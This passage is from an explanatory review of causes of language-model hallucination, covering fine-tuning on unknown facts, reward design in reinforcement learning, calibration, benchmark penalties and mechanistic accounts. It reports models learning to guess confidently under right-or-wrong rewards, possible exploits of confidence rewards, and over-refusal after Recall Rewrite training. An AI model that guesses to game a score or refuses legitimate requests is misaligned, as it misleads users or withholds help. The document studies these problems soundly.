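where α and P₀ are constants. Going from 5 to 1 to 50 to 1 therefore adds as many errors as going from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1. The researchers used the fitted lines to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, and the predictions were off by 8.0% on average. The law can only hold within limits, since a logarithm keeps growing. In the 2024 experiments on random sequences, two models had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100 to 1.

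Both papers also report that larger models make more of these errors. The evidence is less convincing here, because many comparisons are between model families that also differ in their training. Within the Pythia family, the average rate in the 2024 experiments was 77.3% for the smallest model and 82.1% for the largest, with no increase between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

The 2025 paper also proposes a remedy, CoDA, which runs the prompt a second time with the neglected word masked. It then lowers the score of tokens that are likely either way:

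score(token) = log P(token | full prompt) − log P(token | masked prompt)

When asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model answered with Bengio, who is Canadian. Masking "African" would leave his name just as likely, so CoDA would lower its score. On the random sequences, CoDA raised Mistral-7B's share of correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5%.

Frequency also affects errors on ordinary questions. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that ChatGPT's wrong answers tend to be better known than the right ones, or more strongly associated with the subject of the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted questions to LLaMA-3-8B by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Hallucinations based on an association with the subject rose from 1% of answers for the least viewed subjects to 14% for the most viewed, while other hallucinations fell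 from 94% to 34%. Errors about obscure subjects thus mostly look like missing facts. Confusion between facts is more of a problem for famous subjects, where the singleton bound predicts few errors.

### Answering from a familiar association

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, model the choice between a common association and a decisive detail. In their model, a prompt activates a "key", meaning a noticeable feature, and the key brings up a "task", meaning a way of answering. The probability of an answer y to a prompt z adds up all such paths:

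P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

In one of their examples, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct path starts from "car wash", where the car has to be present. The shortcut starts from "50 meters", a distance that people usually walk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that short distances come up in 0.9% of training texts and car washes in 0.1%. Suppose also that 80% of the texts on short distances are about how to travel, and 60% of those on car washes are about what washing a car requires. The shortcut has a weight of 0.009 × 0.8 = 0.0072, and the correct path has 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006. If each path leads to its own answer with the same probability, "walk" is 12 times as likely as "drive".

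This result assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two paths. The theorem therefore shows what happens if frequency determines a model's answer, but not that it does so in practice. Hu and colleagues note that a model may avoid the error if the two keys often appeared together in its training data and it learned which one matters.

Four model families answered 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists without web access. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, plus one fact that ruled one of them out. When the questions came with only the two names, error rates ranged from 2.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.23% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When they also came with both scientists' profiles, no error rate exceeded 3.38%, and six of the eight model settings made no errors.

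The researchers also asked about the decisive facts in separate questions. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. More reasoning cut its overall error rate from 23.90% to 6.22%. In another 500 questions, about everyday choices like the car wash, the prompt itself contained the decisive detail. Error rates on these ranged from 3.60% to 36.40%.

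A preference for famous names does not fully explain these errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.30% of the questions, yet every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a common link between a person and something like an award or a university. They could not count such links in the training data, so this explanation remains untested. The results do show that a model can answer correctly about each fact and still fail to use it in a comparison.

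### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not hold

Human annotators or other models write the example answers for fine-tuning, so some contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how such examples affected PaLM 2-S, a Google model.

They first sorted questions about real people, places and works by what the base model could already answer. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of four example questions. For each set, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely token (greedy decoding) and 16 more by sampling.

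| Category | How the base model answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, sampled answer sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. It did best on the test after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, unknown examples did almost no harm. As the model learned more of them, its accuracy fell roughly in a straight line:

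accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on unknown facts, its accuracy even on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning data, which they took as a sign that the model was learning to give ungrounded answers in general.

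### Whether true examples teach guessing

The idea of such a habit is older than the experiment. Gekhman and colleagues trace it to John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg, among others. Their argument has four premises:

1. Fine-tuning data contains true answers that the base model does not hold.
2. Training rewards the model for giving these answers, whether or not it holds the facts.
3. Since the model cannot work out each answer, it learns to give a plausible one whenever it lacks the fact.
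4. It then does the same on new questions.

If all four premises hold, a model can learn to make false statements from examples that are all true.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning data contains facts the model does not know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) examined a widely used set of conversations written by volunteers and estimated that the small model Qwen3-4B could not reliably recall about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge. A larger model would probably recall more. The second premise follows from the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the target text.

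Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the other two premises in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that if a model cannot tell unfamiliar questions apart, it can still lower its loss by giving all of them the same "blind guess". Under cross-entropy, the best blind guess is the distribution of target answers to the unfamiliar training questions.

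Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version of the data, the target answers were spread evenly over the four letters for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. When the model was tested on new questions, its predictions moved closer to an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. When the training targets were spread evenly for all questions, its predictions moved toward an even split over all four letters instead.

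In another experiment, a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions learned to give this reply mostly to unfamiliar test questions. In a control, the same number of "I don't know" targets went to questions chosen without regard to familiarity, and the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. A model can thus learn to abstain when it lacks knowledge, but only if the training examples pair "I don't know" with questions that are unfamiliar to it. If unfamiliar training questions always come with specific answers, the model learns to give specific answers to unfamiliar questions by default.

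### Overwriting as a rival explanation

The fall in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues found may have a different cause. The weights that store new facts also store old ones, so learning new facts can damage the old. Zucchet and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned their models on facts about new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they had learned about the original people, before learning much about the new ones. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network without attention showed the same behavior, so the researchers concluded that the damage was mainly in the feed-forward layers.

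In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data peaked at about 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned unknown facts. It stayed stable when the fine-tuning data contained only known facts.

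They then taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had city-like names made from parts of real names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the city-like names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes cut it by no more than 4. This counts against the idea that the examples taught a general habit of guessing, since both kinds of name should then have done similar harm. It also counts against the idea that the model ran out of room to store facts.

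Names that mixed the two kinds fell in between. For 10,000 new facts, the harm increased with how similar the model's internal vectors for the new names were to those for real cities before fine-tuning:

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
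| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a vector k for each place to a vector u for each country. One training step on a new fact changes the score of country y for an old place by approximately

η × ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, u_new is the vector for the new fact's country, and ū is the average country vector under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets are dot products, which are large when two vectors point in similar directions. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan are similar. If many such changes add up, Greece's score for Milan can exceed Italy's. A random code overlaps less with Milan, so it changes Milan's scores less.

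The spread to other kinds of question may have a similar cause. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on new facts in one task and tested them on variants of that task. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on variants with similar wording, even when their meaning differed, but by only 6 to 7 points on variants with different wording, even when their meaning was the same. Unlike Zucchet and colleagues, they found that attention to the person's name weakened as errors increased. Attention depends on vectors that earlier feed-forward layers change, so the weaker attention could partly result from damage in those layers.

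Overwriting explains much of the accuracy loss, but fine-tuning may also teach the model to guess. Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions that the model used to answer correctly, so their measure would miss a greater tendency to answer questions about people it has no information about. The original experiment could not detect this change either, because its models answered every question. The random codes are also so unlike names that a habit learned from them might not carry over to real cities.

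Becker and colleagues come closer to testing for the habit itself. They split the answers in their training data into individual claims and checked which ones Qwen3-4B could recall. They then made three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Of the claims that required knowledge, the model could recall all in the first set, half in the second and none in the third. After fine-tuning a model on each set, they asked each one for biographies of 500 people.

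| Known claims in training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims in the biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The training data for all three models contained the same number of refusals, but only the first model refused often. This fits Kang and colleagues' result, because only the first set's answers stayed within what the model had already learned. Overwriting alone would not obviously make a model refuse less often. The number of claims per answer also varied, from 12.6 to 16.5, and the test used only one small model. Still, the test and the trivia experiment together are good evidence that training on true examples can lead a model to assert things it has not learned.

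Training data with half unknown claims did about as much harm here as data with only unknown claims, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of unknown facts grew. Dang and colleagues found that accuracy fell slowly when the training data included some known facts of a given type, such as people's majors, until new facts of that type dominated. When they removed the known facts of that type, even a few new ones did severe harm. The three experiments measure different things, so they do not settle how many unknown facts a training set can safely contain.

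### Remedies

Developers who do not need the model to learn new facts can stop training early or remove the unknown examples. Both worked in the experiment on PaLM 2-S. But training only on "highly known" facts gave lower accuracy (40.5%) than training on "maybe known" ones (43.6%), because the latter improved the model's recall of facts it held less firmly.

Developers can also limit which weights change. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned to answer in the right format but learned almost none of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. Training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training the whole model, which supports the view that the damage occurs mainly in those layers.

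If a model needs to learn new facts, self-distillation can protect the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained it on known and new facts together, adding a penalty when its next-token distributions moved away from the copy's. This reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses, the method reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the responses worse.

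The order of training examples also affects accuracy. Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts and saved a small set of known facts for the end. When known facts made up 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and clearly more accurate than one trained on the same data in random order. Zucchet and colleagues had less success mixing old biographies into the new data, which helped the model recover old facts but did not prevent the early collapse.

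*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) found that a model may use a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. Rewriting the training text or discarding some of the weight changes reduced this by 50–95%.

Preserving old facts does not teach a model when to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues tried to teach this by replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, this raised accuracy on answered questions from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions. Out of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

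Becker and colleagues extended the idea to long answers with a method called Recall Rewrite. For each claim in a training answer, another model writes five questions, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. A rewriting model then removes the claims that fail this test, or writes a refusal if too little is left.

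In the biography test, this raised the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 56.2%. However, the model refused 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. Recall Rewrite also led the model to refuse requests that didn't call for facts. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 requests, most of them for creative writing. An older method, FLAME, trains the model on the base model's own answers, assuming that these stay within its knowledge. It did not improve accuracy, probably because the base model's answers also contain hallucinations.

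## How later training rewards guessing

Fine-tuning on facts a model does not know can teach it to guess as a side effect, while reinforcement learning can reward guessing directly. In this kind of post-training, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score given to "I don't know" partly determines how often the model says it later.

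### Why right-or-wrong scoring favors guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule:

1. A question has a finite list of plausible answers, and the grader accepts at least one that is not an abstention.
2. The probabilities that the various answers are correct therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero.
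3. The expected score of an answer is the probability that it is correct. The best guess therefore has an expected score above zero, while an abstention always scores zero.

Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 3,650 strangers. A model that guesses a random date for each scores about 10 points and makes about 3,640 false statements. A model that answers "I don't know" every time scores zero. The proof makes no assumptions about how the model finds its answers, so it also applies to a model that searches the web and finds nothing conclusive.

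### A penalty for wrong answers

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores 0. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the grader should therefore set

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints this penalty as 2, but the *Nature* version has the right number. The table shows what happens to an answer that is 60% likely to be correct.

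| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score of answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error.

Some exams for people, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this and explained them in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want AI benchmarks to state the penalty in each question too, which they call an "open rubric". If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains more often scores better when the penalty is high, and a model that guesses more often scores better when it is low. If the penalty is stated, a single model can adjust and do best in both cases. The right threshold also depends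 on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how much weight an elevator can carry.

### How benchmarks and training rewards act on a model

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks encourage hallucination indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and models. The scores themselves do not change a model's weights, and OpenAI's summary of the work says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

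"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another language model rate replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with hallucinated facts.

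Ranking models by accuracy can favor the one that guesses more. Kalai and colleagues found that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, so this ranking did not determine that decision. There is strong evidence that benchmarks reward guessing, but much less on how far they have influenced developers' choices.

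A reward in reinforcement learning changes the model's weights directly, whether or not the developer looks at any benchmark. In group relative policy optimization, a common method, the model responds to the same question several times. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and responses that score below it less likely. Suppose that in eight attempts, the model guesses right once, guesses wrong twice and abstains five times. The table shows how far each kind of response scores above or below the average.

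| Answer | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right guess (1) | +0.875 | +1.625 |
| Wrong guess (2) | −0.125 | −2.375 |
| "I don't know" (5) | −0.125 | +0.625 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, training makes "I don't know" less likely, just as it does a wrong guess. If no guess is right, all eight answers score 0, so training on this question does not favor abstaining over guessing. With the penalty, training makes abstentions more likely and wrong guesses much less likely.

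### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

In 2023, OpenAI measured a decline in GPT-4's calibration after reinforcement learning, which was an early sign of this effect. Co-author Santosh Vempala said in a talk on the work by Kalai and colleagues that post-training had reduced both hallucination and calibration. OpenAI's measurements cannot show whether right-or-wrong rewards caused the decline, because it trained GPT-4 largely on people's preferences between answers.

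Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the reward more directly in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine information from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. One version received a right-or-wrong reward. Another also had to state its confidence and received a reward that depended on how accurate that confidence was.

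The researchers measured calibration by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The calibration error is the average gap between the two. For example, a model that always states 90% confidence and is right half the time has a calibration error of 0.4.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
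|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward lowered calibration error on HotpotQA, probably because the model became more accurate while remaining highly confident. But its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On the other tests, accuracy barely changed and calibration error rose. Training on math problems had a similar effect. The error fell from 0.39 to 0.26 on math and rose from 0.45 to 0.49 elsewhere.

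These increases are modest, and the model was already badly calibrated before reinforcement learning. The version with the right-or-wrong reward was also not trained to state its confidence. Asking it to reason about its uncertainty during the test reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the change of reward accounted for most of the improvement.

### How to reward accurate confidence

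In the reward that Damani and colleagues propose, c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to judge probabilities. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 receives 0.99 points. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at the same confidence, but only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.1.

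If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states a confidence of q, the expected value of the squared term is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct.

Some other measures of confidence can reward an absurd answer more than an honest one. If the reward used the logarithm of the stated probability instead of the squared error, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of about −0.31, while an absurd answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies which rewards prevent this kind of exploit. It notes that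 Damani and colleagues tried some exploitable rewards but did not find concrete evidence that models exploited them on practical datasets.

Even the Brier reward doesn't teach a model to abstain. The expected reward, p², is above zero for any answer with some chance of being correct, while abstaining earns nothing, so the model learns to guess and attach a low confidence to the guess. A developer could withhold answers below some confidence, but the threshold would work only as well as the model's calibration. After this training, the calibration error on unfamiliar tests was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

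*CalibraRL* (2026) penalizes errors when training models that answer from retrieved documents. The reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus a weighted Brier penalty, so a wrong answer never earns more than −1, however low the model's confidence.

### Unanswerable questions

Right-or-wrong rewards can also make models answer questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition math problems. All the problems had answers, so a refusal never earned a reward.

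For one test, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make solvable problems unanswerable. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the solver has to find it given that the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The altered version left out that the numbers start with 1. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer fits the altered problem, but so does 7, if the numbers run from 1 to 69.

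Refusal rates fell in all four models after training, both on this test and on two sets of unanswerable questions labeled by people. On math word problems, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. The models had refused few such questions even before training, although the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only refusals on them. The same model now refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school math and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition. The smallest model hardly changed with 10% unanswerable problems but refused about 90% of unanswerable questions with 30%. A 50% share did more harm, lowering the Qwen2.5-7B base model's average accuracy on answerable problems to about 45%, compared with 55% without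 unanswerable problems in training.

Training on unanswerable math also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals of unanswerable factual questions from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. However, all the answerable questions in their tests were about math, so the models may also have become too ready to refuse factual questions they could answer. Noticing that a math problem lacks a necessary condition is also different from noticing that one doesn't know a fact, such as a person's birthday. The results do show that a reward can greatly raise or lower refusal rates within a single training run.

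### Post-training can also reduce hallucination

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several post-training methods do reduce hallucination, including reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Some of this improvement is on conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which models can copy from false training text, so it is weaker evidence about how models handle facts they never learned.

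Some newer commercial models guess less than earlier ones. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini, mainly because it abstained more. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave wrong answers to 51% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The comparison does not show which change in training was responsible, but it does show that further post-training does not always make guessing worse.

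### What changes when the question states the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty would make a remedy for hallucination look more worthwhile. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. In the remedy, a model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

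Each table cell gives the result without the check, then with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right answers, scoring hidden | Wrong answers, scoring hidden | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
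| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the scoring was hidden, the check cut wrong answers by about two-thirds in three of the four models and by a third in the other, Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy in all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring, the check improved every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9.

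Because abstaining is pointless at a penalty of 0, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. This change in the remedy explains how it could raise accuracy here after lowering it before. The comparison is still useful, because a model can only switch procedures like this if it knows the scoring rule.

Stating the penalty also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the scoring was hidden and 0.18 when it was stated. The four models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

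When the question included an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, so the model had mostly been right to abstain.

The study shows that a benchmark with stated penalties would favor a method that reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues did not train any models, so the study does not show that training on such questions would reduce hallucination in ordinary conversations. They acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty or a confidence threshold.

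### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test as an alternative to benchmarks that reward guessing. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

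The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The denominator is the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. The two highest rates below and the figure for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from two Artificial Analysis articles, "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026) and "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026). The others come from the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

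| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | Not stated | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 8. Its hallucination rate is 12/20, or 60%. Another model answers 40 correctly, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 48. Its rate is 12/60, or 20%, although it gave the same number of wrong answers.

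Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best overall score on the test, is a real example. At maximum effort it answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. So it got about 12% of all questions wrong, which is roughly 57% of those it did not answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its main ranking of models, so at least one prominent ranking now discourages guessing. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the overall index and a low hallucination rate for another 5%. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50%. Under these weights, answering one more question raises its expected index only if the answer is more than about two-thirds likely to be correct.

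The range from 4% to 59% shows that a leading model can abstain on most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. But the rates don't reveal which models were trained with right-or-wrong rewards and which with penalties for errors, because the companies' models differ in many other ways, including their pretraining data. Settings also affect the rate, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

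The questions that count toward the rate also differ from model to model. A model that knows a lot about a subject may fail mainly on questions where it has a plausible but wrong answer, while a model that knows little can more easily tell that it has no answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that is asked a question in Māori and can simply say it knows no Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. This may be one reason LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a lower rate than much more capable ones.

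## Wrong next-token predictions inside the transformer

Models also make mistakes when the information they need is in the prompt or in their weights. In these cases the network gives a wrong token the highest probability, so the answer would be wrong even if decoding always picked the most likely token. Ji and colleagues grouped these errors with sampling errors under the term "erroneous decoding".

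*Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Chuang, 2026) distinguishes parametric hallucinations, which depart from facts about the world, from contextual hallucinations, which depart from facts in the prompt. Chuang notes that a model may fail to use a fact stored in its weights.

### One question on its way through the layers

Suppose the prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", and the right next token is "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older decoder-only models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts like this. They found roughly this sequence:

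1. In the early layers, attention gathers the name at its last token, "Music", and the feed-forward networks add facts about the company to the vector there.
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.
3. In later layers, attention at the last position extracts the owner from the vector at "Music".
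4. The model converts the final vector at the last position into next-token probabilities.

To see what the vector at the end of a name contains, the researchers converted it into token scores as if it came from the last layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

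They also blocked attention from the last position to chosen tokens, over a few neighboring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, blocking attention to the name cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Because the intervention itself lowered the probability, this is causal evidence that right answers depend on these transfers. But they used only prompts that the models completed correctly, about 1,200 for each model, so the experiment does not show which step fails when an answer is wrong.

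*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) compares right and wrong answers in Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-J, and finds failures at two of the steps. In an "enrichment hallucination", the early layers add too little information about the right answer to the vector for the subject's name. In an "extraction hallucination", they add enough, but attention in the upper layers does not separate the right answer from the subject's other attributes, so the model answers wrongly despite having the knowledge. The paper counts a wrong answer as an extraction hallucination if the right answer ranked in about the top 1% of the vocabulary, which is 320 tokens for Llama 2. This comparison shows where right and wrong answers differ inside the model, which is weaker evidence of a cause than blocking a step.

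The relation in a prompt can also push a model towards a wrong answer. Each layer has several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies "relation heads", which respond to words like "is owned by" and raise the scores of typical answers, whatever the subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they add 3 points to "Sony" and 2 to "Apple". If the vector for Beats Music adds another 2 points to "Apple", the right answer scores higher, by 4 to 3. If it adds only half a point, "Sony" scores higher, by 3 to 2.5.

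Replacing the activity of the top relation heads with activity from other prompts did not reduce the models' performance on average. This supports the claim that the heads ignore the subject, although early results suggest that the claim is less true of larger models. If the heads ignore the subject, that also explains why plausible wrong answers rank high even when the model gets the question right.

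In the last step, the right answer may not become more likely than a wrong one that was likely from the start. Chuang illustrates this with the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle" stays about the same from layer to layer, while the probability of the right answer, "Olympia", gradually grows. If it has not grown enough by the last layer, the model will write "Seattle". One decoding method exploits this difference by contrasting the layers.

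### How attention selects its source

Attention is involved in most of these steps, and Ji and colleagues had already listed attention to the wrong part of the source as a cause of hallucination in encoder-decoder models. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) gives a possible example, in which a source describes the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 ft) tall and the answer gives its height as 1,083 metres.

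An attention head computes a query vector q at the current position, and a key vector k and a value vector v at every position it can attend to. The weight on position i depends on how well its key matches the query:

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

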